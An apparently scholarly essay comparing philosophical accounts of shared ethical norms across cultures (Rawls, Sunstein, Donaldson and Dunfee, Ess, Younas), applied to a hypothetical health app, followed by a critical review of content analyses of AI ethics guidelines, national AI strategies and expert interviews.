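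Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher in Bangkok, applied the distinction to the internet in *Global Culture, Local Cultures, and the Internet* (1998). He studied two discussions in soc.culture.thai, a newsgroup (an early kind of online forum). In one, people criticized Thailand's government and politicians, and in the other they argued about whether everyone in the group should write in Thai. Hongladarom concluded that the internet was reproducing existing cultural boundaries while adding a thin "cosmopolitan culture" that let people from different places communicate. Two discussions are weak evidence of how Thais in general used the internet, but they count against the prediction that everyone who shares a technology will come to share a way of life.

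In *Negotiating the Global and the Local* (2000), Hongladarom extended the idea to intellectual property. Thai artists traditionally did not claim their works as their own, and people believed that gods had made the great Buddha images. As Thailand traded more, it began to protect intellectual property. Hongladarom thinks Thais need to share only the parts of these rights that trade requires, and need not adopt the Western philosophy behind them.

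A harder case in the same article is Pantip.com, a popular Thai forum. The first of its eight rules for posting banned all criticism of the king and his family. Hongladarom defends the ban as an expression of the members' reverence. He adds that free speech depends on a stable community, which the monarchy had helped to preserve. A critic could start from the same thin norm of free speech and conclude that the forum was violating it, and the distinction between thick and thin does not resolve their disagreement.

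A thin norm against tyranny has the same limitation when applied to the health app. It would forbid the company to hand records to a secret police force, and it would permit both the original single-user account and the shared account. But some people would call a father who reads his adult daughter's medical records a tyrant, and others would call him a good father. People have to draw on their thick morality to decide what counts as tyranny at home, so the thin norm doesn't settle whether the shared account is acceptable.

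### Overlapping consensus

John Rawls asked how citizens with different religions and philosophies could live under one constitution for generations. He thought a truce, which he called a modus vivendi, would not last, because each side might keep to it only while it was too weak to win. In an overlapping consensus, by contrast, each group thinks the common norm is right. As *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* explains, the consensus has a "moral object and moral grounds", so it does not depend on lucky circumstances.

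ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which people can find grounds for the same human rights in both Buddhism and Western philosophies, although these differ a good deal over how important the individual human being is in the cosmos. Ess describes an agreement in *East–West Perspectives on Privacy, Ethical Pluralism and Global Information Ethics* that looks more like a modus vivendi. China accepted international protections for participants in medical research as a condition of joining the World Trade Organization. These protections were foreign to its earlier medical practice, but China accepted them because the economic advantages were too great to turn down, and it might lose its reason to comply if those advantages disappeared.

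For the app, people might agree on the norm that the company may not use a person's records without that person's informed agreement. A liberal would support it out of respect for autonomy. Someone who puts the family first might support it because relatives cannot decide well together if they are deceiving one of the family. If both sides sincerely accept the norm, the single-user and shared accounts are permissible and the household account is not. If people in the second country believe that the head of a family should consent for its adults, there is no consensus on the point, and Rawls's method gives no verdict. Within a liberal democracy, Rawls could set aside as unreasonable a doctrine that denied adults equal standing, but people in other countries may dispute equal standing itself.

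Wong objected in 2009 that norms people share for different reasons may end up with no moral content. Johnny Søraker, another information ethicist, worried that such agreements would be fragile. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is more robust when several traditions support it, provided that each has substantial reasons and no culture is using the agreement to force its values on the rest. A norm with several supports can indeed survive the loss of one, but people's reasons for accepting a norm also affect how they apply it to new cases. According to Ess, for example, data protection in Thailand, China and Hong Kong developed largely because it helps online commerce. People who support privacy for that reason will want to protect a shopper's card number, but may see little need to protect a patient's file in a state hospital that sells nothing online.

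### Agreement on particular cases

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases in which people reach the same practical conclusion without settling the theory behind it. Two judges may both rule for a tenant, one because the landlord broke a promise and the other because evictions harm children. The judges may agree on nothing more general than the ruling, whereas Rawls's citizens share a political principle.

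ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues expect practical agreements that don't require a shared ethical theory to help with AI. They point out that many important treaties, including the one that bans nuclear weapons, would have been impossible if countries had first had to agree on fundamental ethics. The members of that treaty agreed on a text without sharing a philosophy, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. Conflicting interests can block a practical agreement just as easily as differences in theory can.

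Regulators from the app's two countries could go through a list of cases. They would probably agree to forbid selling records to insurers, to let relatives see the file of an unconscious patient, and to let a woman show her results to her sister. The shared account could go on sale on that basis. If the regulators disagreed about whether a father may read his daughter's file against her wishes, the household account would have to wait, or each country would decide for itself.

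This is the easiest of the five accounts to use, and nobody has to give up a religion or a philosophy to accept it. But the agreement covers only the cases on the list. Suppose the company adds a feature that detects early pregnancy from changes in sleep and heart rate. The regulators never said why the sister may see the results and the insurer may not, so they have no shared reason to apply to the new feature and must negotiate again. Renegotiating may be tolerable for a treaty on one type of weapon, but it is much harder for software whose makers update it every few weeks.

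### Hypernorms and moral free space

Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee, two American scholars of business ethics, studied a problem much like the app company's: how firms that operate in several countries should decide which local customs to follow. In the 1990s, they developed an answer based on an imaginary contract. They argued that rational people who did not know which economic communities they would belong to would let each community write many of its own rules. They call this area of discretion "moral free space". One of Donaldson's examples is gift-giving in Japanese business, which a foreign firm may join in even if its code at home discourages gifts.

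For Donaldson and Dunfee, a local norm must pass two tests before it binds anyone. First, it must be authentic, which means that most members of the community approve of it and most follow it. Members must also be free to object to the norm and to leave the community. Second, it must be compatible with "hypernorms", principles so basic that people can use them to judge all other norms. Donaldson and Dunfee looked for hypernorms where religions, philosophies and international documents converge, but did not offer a final list. They also suggested rules of thumb for conflicts between norms that pass both tests. For instance, a community's own norm should govern dealings that don't seriously affect outsiders, and otherwise the norms of larger communities should tend to take priority.

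To apply this to the app, the company would need to find out whether most adults in the second country, including the younger ones, approve of letting the head of the family consent for them, and whether a daughter can refuse without losing her home. Donaldson and Dunfee were thinking mainly of firms, industries and other economic communities, and a family is much harder to leave than an employer. Where women cannot object or leave, the custom is not authentic and the company has no duty to follow it. The shared account, by contrast, fits easily within moral free space.

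Even an authentic custom would fail if individual consent to medical care were a hypernorm. International codes on medical research are evidence that it is, but many families and doctors have long treated care as a family decision, so the question remains undecided. The rules of thumb do suggest a distinction that none of the other accounts draws as readily. When relatives read one another's records, the effects may stay within the community. When the company uses the same records to train a model for patients worldwide, the effects reach beyond the community, so the local custom has a weaker claim. A father's tick might therefore count for the first use but not the second.

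The majority test is a weakness because most people can support a custom that harms the rest. The minority must rely on the hypernorms and the freedom to object for protection, but Donaldson and Dunfee left the list of hypernorms open.

### Ess's pros hen pluralism

Ess draws an analogy with the meanings of words. "Bat" has two unrelated meanings, a flying mammal and a stick for hitting baseballs. Aristotle noticed that the meanings of "healthy" are different but related. A diet is healthy because it helps to produce health, while good kidney function is healthy because it is a sign of health. Both meanings refer to health, and nobody could understand either without knowing what health is. Scholars call such words pros hen equivocals, from the Greek for "towards one".

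Ess thinks that the practices of different cultures can be related in the same way. Two communities may do different things, for different reasons, while aiming at the same norm. Ess prefers this to Rawls's overlapping consensus because it does not require the communities to share an identical element. He warns that people who insist on common ground may come to despise those who do not share it. He also associates overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, which seems unfair because Rawls introduced the idea as an alternative to one. A better reason for Ess's preference is that Rawls designed the consensus for liberal democracies. In *Cybernetic Pluralism in an Emerging Global Information and Computing Ethics* (2007), Ess says that he and Hongladarom want a dialogue that reaches beyond liberal states and lets participants bring their own backgrounds to it.

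People need practical judgment, which Aristotle called phronesis, to decide whether two practices aim at the same norm, because no formula can establish this. Phronesis is the ability to see what a general principle requires in a particular situation. Ess compares it to the skill of the ship's pilot in Plato's *Republic*, who can tell what is possible from what is not and corrects course after a mistake. People acquire this skill through practice. Even skilled people will disagree, and more than one of their answers may be legitimate.

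An early example dates from 2000, when Ess and an international committee began writing ethics guidelines for internet research. A Norwegian colleague explained that Norway restricted the recording of people in public places much more tightly than the United States did. Both sets of rules gave great weight to what people in such places expected, but Norwegians and Americans expected different things, so the committee could treat the rules as two applications of one norm. Pluralism is at its most convincing here because the shared norm is definite enough to state in a sentence and explains why the local rules differ.

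### Privacy and consent as test cases

Privacy is Ess's more ambitious example. People in Germany and the United States regard it mainly as an individual right that citizens of a democracy need in order to think and act for themselves. In China and Thailand, Ess writes, privacy has belonged primarily to the family or group, and a person who wanted to keep things from the family could seem to be hiding something shameful. Buddhists have a further reason to be wary of individual privacy, because they hold that the separate self is an illusion that people should try to overcome. Ess nonetheless interprets all these practices as pointing towards privacy in different ways.

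These descriptions are broad, and they were already becoming outdated when Ess wrote them. He reported that young people in Japan, Thailand and China increasingly insisted on individual privacy, which directly contradicted the older ideas. Interviews and surveys are a better guide to what people now believe. But even if the descriptions were accurate, the analogy would have a problem. People can tell whether a diet is healthy by checking its effects on health, which they understand independently of any diet. To judge a privacy practice the same way, they would need to know what privacy is for.

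Family privacy keeps neighbours, employers and the app company away from the family's records, but it does not protect the 24-year-old woman from her father. The household account works well if the purpose of privacy is to keep a household's affairs from outsiders, but not if it is to protect people from anyone who has power over them. Both sides would use the word "privacy", and whether Ess's pluralism permits the design depends on which purpose people choose.

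Informed consent raises the same problem, but its purpose is clearer. Ess cites later work by Hongladarom that contrasts Western ideas of consent, centred on the individual, with Buddhist ideas centred on relationships. A Western researcher might explain a study to one participant, who then signs a form. Elsewhere, the participant's relatives might also listen, and the family might discuss the study for a few days before she agrees. Both procedures can ensure that nobody takes part uninformed or against their will. If her father signs and nobody tells her about the study, the procedure cannot ensure this, even if her whole community calls it "family consent".

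On this understanding of consent, pros hen pluralism permits the single-user and shared accounts and forbids the household account. It also gives the company a good reason to build the shared account, since a screen designed for one person may be a poor way to inform someone who makes decisions with her family. But this conclusion depends on a particular view of what consent is for, which a defender of the household account could dispute.

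### What the practices point towards

In *Charles Ess's Pros Hen Ethical Pluralism* (2021), Hongladarom uses the Indian parable of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and disagree about what the animal is like. He suggests that in ethics, the elephant is the social reality of a particular time and place. The shared norms are those that people now largely agree on because their societies trade, communicate and have to live together.

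Hongladarom's example is Thai privacy, which traditionally depended on rank. Powerful people could keep their affairs out of public view, while ordinary people could not expect the same. He observes that more and more Thais see privacy as a right for everyone, and he cites the youth protests of 2020 as a sign of a wider desire for equality. Thailand and the West can therefore share an endpoint they did not share before. He concedes that if a firmly hierarchical society still existed, it might share no endpoint on privacy with a liberal one. The two might agree only on more general norms, such as those against killing and cheating.

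This concession narrows the theory a good deal, because Ess offered pluralism for the deepest differences. Hongladarom's answer also implies that a sufficiently successful empire could change what is right by changing what most people accept, since the norms that prevail in the world at a given time determine the endpoint. Ess developed his pluralism to resist that kind of colonization. Hongladarom replies that a norm can depend on historical accident and still be valid, because norms are justified when they help the members of a society achieve goals they cherish. But a father and a daughter may cherish different goals, and then somebody has to decide whose goals the norm should serve.

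Kei Hiruta had raised a related objection in a 2006 response to Ess. He found Ess's discussion of shared responses to central ethical problems ambiguous, and argued that Ess should distinguish diversity between cultures from diversity between ethical theories. Someone may accept one kind of diversity without accepting the other. Two hospitals in one city may follow the same consent procedure, although one defends it on utilitarian grounds and the other on Kantian grounds. Two utilitarian hospitals in different countries may follow different procedures because their patients have different needs.

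The ambiguity matters because communities can share a problem much more easily than they can agree on an answer. In *2021 Summer Issue Special*, his introduction to a set of articles on pluralism, Ess welcomes Hongladarom's revision and the idea that the shared aim may emerge in practice instead of being fixed in advance. He also welcomes an article by Rockwell Clancy on China's social credit system. Clancy argues that social credit and Western institutions can both be seen as ways to make strangers cooperate in very large societies, and that this common problem is the "one" towards which they point. Clancy says explicitly that this is not an ethical defence of the system. The disclaimer is necessary because practices that serve the same purpose can differ morally, as wages and slavery do as ways to get work done. An aim as general as cooperation can help outsiders understand a practice,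 but it rules out almost no practice as unacceptable.

### Wong's objections and Ess's replies

Wong has warned that governments can use culture as an excuse. Wong also exchanged criticisms with Ess around a symposium in Oxford in December 2019. Ess sets out three of Wong's objections and answers each.

Wong's first objection is that people can misuse pluralism to justify clear moral evils. Ess replies that people can misuse any doctrine, and gives the example of double effect in the ethics of war. Under this doctrine, commanders may never aim at civilians, but they may sometimes accept civilian deaths as a side effect of attacking a military target. Governments have cynically used it to excuse "collateral damage", and Ess does not think this abuse is a decisive reason to reject it. The reply is fair as far as it goes. But under double effect, critics can check what the commander was aiming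 at. Pros hen pluralism alone gives critics no comparable way to check a father's claim that the household account is his family's way of giving consent.

Ess also relies on practical judgment's capacity to correct itself. He gives much the same answer to the second objection, that pluralism tolerates too many conceptions of the good, including some that are hard to defend. People will make mistakes, he says, but they can learn from them. That depends on someone telling them about the mistake. Plato's pilot can see the ship drift and correct its course himself, but under the household account the person most likely to notice the harm is the daughter, and the design takes away her say. Self-correction is therefore a weaker answer for communities whose members cannot complain safely, which is where abuses are most likely to last.

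The third objection is that pluralism cannot resolve conflicts, and that people sometimes have to take a stand against evils such as genocide, racism and violence against women. Ess largely agrees. He accepts that pluralism will not resolve every conflict, and that taking a stand may come close to monism, the belief that one set of norms is right for everyone, which he otherwise opposes. He starts from human freedom, which he takes as the basis for respect, equality and rights, including the right to disobey. He concludes that pluralism is only "one among several elements of our ethical toolkit".

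This concession preserves pluralism but narrows its role. Freedom and rights now determine what is unacceptable, and pluralism helps people interpret the differences that remain. This position is coherent and probably right, but it is a form of universalism with generous room for local practice. Its proponents must still defend some norms against communities that reject them. The replies mostly succeed in defending pluralism as a way of interpreting differences, but they fail to show that it can set its own limits.

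Ess is aware that his starting point may conflict with cultures that define people by their relationships. He calls this the "Antigone problem", after the heroine of Sophocles' play, who defies the ruler of Thebes to bury her brother. He asks how ethicists can learn from traditions that emphasize family and social roles without losing the individual's freedom to resist. The case of the app is harder in one respect, because the 24-year-old woman needs protection from her family, whereas Antigone defied the state for the sake of hers. A theory that values family roles offers an obvious reason to admire Antigone, but it may offer much less to the other woman.

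Hiruta agreed with Ess that the way to put pluralism into practice was through dialogue and Socratic education, in which people learn by questioning their own views, but warned against too much optimism. The warning also applies to the 2020 replies, because they depend on people who have learned to judge well and want to correct themselves. The company will also have to deal with clinics and families who lack that judgment or desire.

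### Values that arise through exchange

All five accounts largely treat communities as if their values were already formed, and then look for what they have in common. Younas (2025) objects to this starting point in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, arguing that cultures change through contact with one another and that some ethical values do not exist until people from different traditions meet and reason together. He calls this "cultural co-genesis" and compares the result to a mosaic, in which each piece keeps its own character but contributes to a larger pattern. On this view, people from several traditions should work out together what fairness means from the beginning, perhaps drawing on distributive justice, Confucian harmony and Indigenous reciprocity, instead of translating a meaning that the writers of AI principles have already settled on.

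One kind of support Younas offers is a survey of stories about powerful non-human beings. Western writers often imagine advanced AI as a threat to human survival, but Younas finds Islamic, Confucian, Indigenous and African traditions in which the arrival of a powerful being can be a moral test or a call to restore balance. The survey is evidence that cultures have different ideas to draw on when thinking about AI, but not that AI is less dangerous, since the danger depends on what the systems do. It also does not show a new value emerging from contact.

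The other is Younas's own reading of a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles from around the world. He finds recurring themes, such as fairness, privacy and accountability, and many documents that refer to or echo one another. He takes this as a sign that cultures are already creating an ethics together. But documents also echo one another when drafters copy an influential text, or when a few governments and companies set the terms and others follow. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing who proposed a norm, who changed it and what they changed, which a list of shared themes does not include.

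Better evidence of exchange may come from the early internet. Ess cites research by Deborah Wheeler on young people in Kuwait, where custom discouraged unmarried men and women from talking without a chaperone. They used the privacy of chatrooms to talk anyway, and some of these conversations led to love marriages. But young people in Kuwait and neighbouring countries rejected other things that arrived with the internet, such as pornography. They neither adopted Western culture whole nor simply applied their parents' norms. No committee designed this exchange, and their parents might well have forbidden it.

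For the app, Younas's proposal would mean inviting patients, relatives and clinicians from both countries to design the consent process together before the engineers write any code. They might improve on both the shared account and the household account, for example by letting a patient name one trusted relative to help explain a diagnosis to the others. That would be an advantage over the five philosophical accounts, which can only be used to judge designs that someone has already proposed. But Younas wants the participants to meet on equal terms, and families and countries seldom do. The woman of 24 would need a place at the workshop and the freedom to disagree with her father without being punished at home. A norm that protects her has to be in force before the exchange begins, so it cannot be one of the values the exchange produces.

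## What comparisons of ethics guidelines and national strategies show

Researchers can read the norms that communities have written down to see whether those norms agree, which is separate from the philosophical question of how communities might share a norm. Since 2019, several teams have done this for AI using content analysis, a method for turning a collection of texts into counts.

### How a content analysis works

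Researchers choose a type of document, search for examples and write a codebook, a list of labels ("codes") with a rule for when each one applies. They may take the codes from earlier theory or develop them as they read. They then mark each code as present or absent in each document and add up the marks.

Marking takes judgment, so two people often code the same documents separately and compare their answers. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, did this with guidance for schools from 35 American states and Puerto Rico. Two coders answered 28 yes-or-no questions about the 36 sets of guidance, such as whether each one mentions algorithmic bias, and agreed 86.3 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

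κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders' kappa was 0.73, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.49. Their agreement exceeded chance by 0.37, out of a possible 0.51. Even so, when they had an AI model check their work, it flagged 145 of 1,080 entries, and they judged 60 of those flags correct.

Kappa measures how consistently two people apply a codebook, but a badly designed codebook can still make guidelines appear to agree. Suppose one guideline tells companies to audit hiring software for racial bias, and another tells them to bring AI to poor regions. If each norm has its own code, each code appears in only one of the two documents, but if both norms are coded as "fairness", that code appears in both. A merged code appears in at least as many documents as any of the codes it replaces, so broad codes tend to find more agreement in the same texts.

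### The principles that recur

The best-known review, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), is now mainly of historical interest. Its search ended in April 2019, before either the OECD or UNESCO had adopted its AI principles. The review collected 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI and grouped 1,180 passages from them into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The other six were beneficence, or doing good (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

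The ranking partly reflects how the codebook grouped labels. More than a dozen labels counted towards "justice and fairness", including diversity, accessibility, consistency and the right to challenge a decision. Only two counted towards privacy. Privacy may therefore rank below fairness because its category was narrower, not because fewer authors cared about it.

The documents came mostly from rich countries. The United States produced 20, the United Kingdom 14, and EU institutions and other member states together 19. Japan produced four. No African or South American country issued any, although some of the international organizations in the sample have members there. The list also includes documents from India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so Hongladarom's later description of all 84 as coming from the West and Japan is close but not exact.

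To get a larger and more varied sample, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) assembled 200 documents from 37 countries for *Worldwide AI ethics*. They found 17 recurring groups of principles, of which the most common were transparency, reliability and safety, fairness, privacy, and accountability. The United States still produced 58 of the documents, the United Kingdom 24 and Germany 20, compared with 11 from China, seven from Latin America and one each from India and Africa. They doubt that these counts reflect how much each region has thought about the subject, since China, for example, published more AI research papers than the United States in 2019. They suspect that they missed a good deal because of their own languages and search methods.

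The three studies' findings of a consensus are not independent, because their sources overlap. The second review includes many of the same documents as the first, including guidelines from IBM, Telefónica and the Finnish company Tieto. Corrêa and colleagues and Younas both drew on a database called Linking AI Principles.

The data suggest that the kind of organization behind a guideline matters, perhaps as much as the continent it comes from. The five most common groups of principles were the same in Europe and North America, and Asia differed only in ranking beneficence fifth and accountability sixth. But governments most often mentioned transparency, companies reliability, and civil-society groups fairness.

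### One word, several duties

Jobin and colleagues reported an emerging convergence on five principles, but "substantive divergence" over what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how people should carry them out. For transparency, some documents called for developers to disclose source code, and others for them to disclose how they use data or what their systems cannot do. The documents variously named developers, designers, institutions and whole industries as responsible, and differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable. Later writers tend to remember the convergence better than the divergence. In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) credit Jobin and colleagues with noting "a general convergence", then object that people who accept the same principles may understand them differently. The 2019 review had already found this.

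Corrêa and colleagues give similar examples. One document defines fairness as providing economic opportunities for all, and another as not causing unjust harm. Their own categories also hide disagreements. One category combines "freedom/autonomy/democratic values/technological sovereignty", so a campaigner against state surveillance and a government seeking independence from foreign suppliers could both count as supporters of the same principle. The difference between their aims matters when deciding between universal rights and community authority.

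They also repeat a contrast from an earlier review by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, which found privacy in 97 percent of 36 documents. The review counted two papers from 2018 as endorsing privacy. A Chinese white paper accepted that AI could obtain more information about people than they had agreed to share, while an Indian discussion paper argued that the public must learn enough about data to give effective consent.

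Fung and Etienne make the most detailed comparison of this kind. They set eight principles from a Chinese national committee on AI governance beside seven requirements from an expert group appointed by the European Commission. Both texts date from 2019 and seem similar at first.

| Shared word | Chinese principles | EU requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Companies and criminals must not misuse personal data, but the state keeps full access. | Neither companies nor the state may misuse personal data. |
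| Fairness | Developers should help all industries and poorer regions to benefit, and remove prejudice "as much as possible". | AI "must be fair", especially to people at risk of discrimination because of gender, ethnicity or disability. |
| Transparency | Developers should "continuously improve" it. | Processes have to be transparent. |

A content analysis would record three agreements here, but the three cases are quite different. On fairness, a company could satisfy both texts by testing its software for discrimination and also offering it in poorer regions. The texts differ on transparency mainly in strictness, since a developer who makes an obscure system slightly clearer each year is following the Chinese principle but may still fail the European requirement. On privacy, they conflict over whether the state may read people's data. Fung and Etienne conclude that the two sets are complementary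 and that countries should adopt them together. That is reasonable advice on fairness, but nobody can follow it on state access to data. (A Chinese law passed later in 2021 did set some rules for state bodies, with wide exceptions.)

Fung and Etienne trace the differences to Confucian respect for the heads of state and family and to the European Enlightenment's concern with individual freedom, but the texts alone cannot establish this. A simpler explanation for why the Chinese privacy rule leaves out the government is that a government committee wrote it, although officials appointed the European group too. Fung and Etienne mention that the Japanese, who share much of the Confucian heritage, have relatively little trust in their government. Chinese scholars also draw on European sources. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* examined 110 Chinese academic papers that cited ethical guidelines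 for AI. Of these, 43 cited the GDPR, 40 the European expert group, and 28 guidelines from the Chinese government.

### National AI strategies

Most of the documents in the early reviews were not binding, and many came from companies. A national AI strategy is usually not a law either, but it records what a government says it intends to do. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, looked for such strategies in 205 states and found that 95 had published one. They excluded strategies they could not obtain or that were not in English, counted updated versions separately, and ended up with 74 national strategies and three regional ones.

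They divided the contents into goals (what the government wants), approaches (how it plans to achieve it) and principles (what it promises to respect in doing so). For every code, they copied the supporting passage into a spreadsheet so another researcher could check the coding. They do not report how often two coders agreed.

| Code | Type | Strategies (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | Approach | 71 |
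| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 |
| Build capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Become an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Respect human dignity | Principle | fewer than 35 |
| Ensure diversity and inclusion | Principle | fewer than 35 |
| Encourage public consultations | Approach | fewer than 30 |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

Nearly every government that publishes a strategy promises ethical AI, but far fewer promise to protect dignity or consult the public. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence-within-convergence" and warn of ethics washing, in which governments adopt ethical language without making commitments to match. The warning is sensible, but the two most striking figures in the table need careful reading.

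"Ethical AI use" is a broad code with ten narrower ones under it, from privacy and dignity to reliability. A government that promised reliable software and one that promised to protect human dignity could both be among the 68. The figure of 23 for human rights is narrower because it covers only strategies that treat rights as a goal. The codebook has a separate entry for strategies that uphold rights as a principle, so a government that wants economic growth but promises to respect human rights while pursuing it may not be among the 23. It would therefore be wrong to say that the other 51 of the 74 strategies ignore human rights. Leaving a goal out of a strategy also doesn't mean that a government rejects it. Few strategies list national security as a goal, but governments plainly care about it, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that many deal with it in separate documents.

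Faveri and Bhasin also conclude that strategies are becoming more alike, and that the trend sped up after 2020. Their study is good evidence that the strategies share many elements, but much weaker evidence that they have become more alike. The charts show how many strategies contained each code in each year, but governments published 18 of the strategies in 2019 and only three in 2017, so a code can become more frequent just because there are more documents. Dividing by the yearly total would normally solve this problem, but Faveri and Bhasin point out that with three documents in a year, a single strategy moves the result by 33 percentage points.

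### Regions and their members

Faveri and Bhasin also compared each regional strategy with those of the region's members. The African Union's strategy matched best, as its members repeated its priorities of growth, benefits to society, ethical use and data protection, and only two of their goals were missing from it. EU members agreed with the European Commission on economic goals, skills and regulation. The Commission emphasized diversity and inclusion more than most members did, but mentioned human rights and national security less often. The Nordic and Baltic countries shared their regional strategy's general commitment to ethics, democracy and transparency, but many of their practical goals did not appear in it.

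This result suggests that similar documents are not a reliable sign of similar cultures. The African Union has 55 members with many languages, religions and legal systems, whereas the Nordic and Baltic countries are a small group of neighbours that often work together. A likely explanation is that the regional texts differ in length and detail. A strategy that mentions almost everything will match almost any national strategy, and Faveri and Bhasin describe the Nordic-Baltic strategy as closer to a declaration of values than a plan.

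They suggest that African governments with few AI specialists used the continental strategy as a blueprint. This may be true of recent strategies such as Kenya's, from 2025. But Mauritius published its strategy years before the African Union adopted one in 2024, so member states may also have influenced the continental strategy. The European comparison has the same problem, because the Irish and Italian strategies date from 2024 and the Commission's text from 2025. Earlier EU plans may have shaped all three.

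### When copying looks like consensus

If 50 governments separately concluded that AI should be transparent, their agreement would be strong evidence for a shared norm. It would be much weaker evidence if 49 of them had copied the principle from the first, because their judgments would not be independent. The copied endorsements could still be sincere, since a government may adopt a text because it finds it convincing.

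Some overlaps between documents are easy to spot. The G20 took its AI principles from the OECD's, so a researcher who counts both counts one text twice, as *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) points out. The 84 documents in the 2019 review include two versions of the same report by the engineering association IEEE and three annual reports by the AI Now Institute in New York. Thailand's first AI ethics guidelines call for accountability, security and fairness, much like those of Western companies, and the ministry responsible wrote them with Microsoft Thailand and Mahidol University, according to VietnamPlus' *Thailand drafts AI ethics guidelines*. A tally of principles would miss the unresolved tension that Hongladarom (2021), in *The Thailand national AI ethics guideline*, finds in the text between a desire to join the advanced economies and a desire to keep traditional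 values.

Memon and colleagues measured copying directly in the American school guidance by comparing each state's text with a template from TeachAI, a non-profit initiative. They found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases, and Wyoming had used the template word for word. Almost every state mentioned algorithmic bias, data privacy and academic integrity, but this is weak evidence that the 36 education departments reached the same view independently, because 28 of them cited TeachAI and many also cited the same federal privacy laws.

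Local conditions had little effect on what the states wrote. For example, states with more rural pupils were no more likely to discuss rural schools. The exception was Native Americans. Only five documents discussed tribal or Indigenous communities, and the median share of Native pupils was 10.3 percent in the places that wrote them, compared with 0.4 percent in the others. These states are all in one country, so the result may not apply to governments elsewhere, but it shows how a document can combine borrowed general principles with a few passages that reflect the local population.

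Texts can also be similar because they have a common cause, without any copying. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) lists similar administrative problems and a limited vocabulary for describing AI as possible reasons. A borrowed template, technical advice or officials in the same professional network would be evidence of influence, but the large reviews of AI principles did not collect such evidence.

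### Missing languages and missing authors

Jobin and colleagues searched for documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. Corrêa and colleagues used English, German, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and Faveri and Bhasin used only English. None of the three teams could include an Arabic, Hindi or Chinese document unless somebody had translated it. Governments probably translate the texts they most want foreigners to read, and may well write those in the vocabulary foreigners expect. If so, leaving out untranslated documents makes the world's documents look more alike than they are.

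Faveri and Bhasin say they excluded eleven strategies because of language, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as in other languages. Six of these are in Spanish. If they excluded all six, the sample lost two-thirds of the nine Latin American countries with available strategies.

Translation alone would not solve the problem. For *Non-western AI ethics guidelines*, Hongladarom and Jerd Bandasak surveyed non-Western guidelines available in English or Thai. The wording was much the same as in Western guidelines, but they found distinctive cultural elements beneath it. Many of the guidelines simply told people to "be ethical" without explaining what that involved, so readers have to supply their own community's idea of ethics. A coder would probably put such an instruction in the same category as a detailed Western rule.

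Many communities also express their norms in forms other than AI ethics guidelines. Corrêa and colleagues found only one African guideline, but they cite a review reporting that 17 African Union members had data protection and privacy laws. They found only one document by a religious institution, the Vatican's *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, although billions of people take moral guidance from a religion. Governments and companies wrote nearly half of the documents in the sample.

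Even a complete collection of guidelines would record only the views of the people who write them. In the American study, 83 percent of the documents addressed families as people with a stake in how schools use AI. Five states credited students as contributors, and none credited parents.

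## What interviews, surveys and experiments show about differences in values

Researchers have to ask people who do not write guidelines what they want from data and AI, and the answers are harder to interpret than they look. Suppose most patients in one country refuse to share their records with an app company, while most patients in a neighboring country agree. The two groups may disagree about privacy, or they may care about it equally but only one country has courts that punish companies for leaks. The first explanation would be a reason for different rules, while the second would mainly be a reason to improve the weaker courts.

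### Fourteen experts define five values

In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine and colleagues looked for differences in what AI values mean across cultures. They identified 62 people who knew both AI and a particular culture well. Of these, 17 agreed to take part and 14 completed an interview. Three were from Bangladesh, two each from Nigeria and New Zealand, and one each from France, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico, the United States and Zambia. Most were academics or worked in technology. The interviewers listed five values that AI guidelines often mention (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) and said, "Please define each value based on your cultural context."

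The experts described privacy as something that families and communities work out together, taking everyone's reputation into account. They said that people share data with those they know and trust, and that a consent form matters less. One complained that privacy laws "only recognize the individual". To the experts, transparency meant being able to question a decision and trace where it came from. One described farmers who asked how an AI tool had predicted rain. Nobody could explain, so the farmers became uneasy about sharing their data. On fairness, the experts talked less about equal outcomes than about who can use a system and whose language and experience went into it. On this view, a service that needs a fast connection is unfair to people who don't have one.

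Oguine and colleagues use the term "translation gap" for the difference between what the writers of a principle meant and how people elsewhere understand it. In their model, people interpret a global principle through their own history, culture, infrastructure and institutions. Their interpretation may match the intended meaning, but when it doesn't, rules based on the principle fit badly. An expert from Ghana gave the example of social media companies that enforce their own idea of nudity in a country with different customs and laws.

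The model describes a real kind of failure, but the interviews are weak evidence that culture causes it. The instruction encouraged cultural answers and gave experts who think fairness means much the same in Accra as in Boston no obvious opportunity to say so. Some of the supposedly local meanings are also common in Western documents. For example, Jobin and colleagues had already included accessibility under fairness in their review of mostly Western guidelines.

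The most vivid quotation about privacy contrasts the Western individual with the Māori extended family, but the paper credits it to an academic listed under Bangladesh. This may be a labelling mistake, since two of the experts were from New Zealand, but readers cannot tell whether the speaker is a Māori person describing family life or an outsider generalizing about it. The interviews also do not settle who inside the family should be protected from whom, a question the philosophical accounts of group privacy had difficulty answering.

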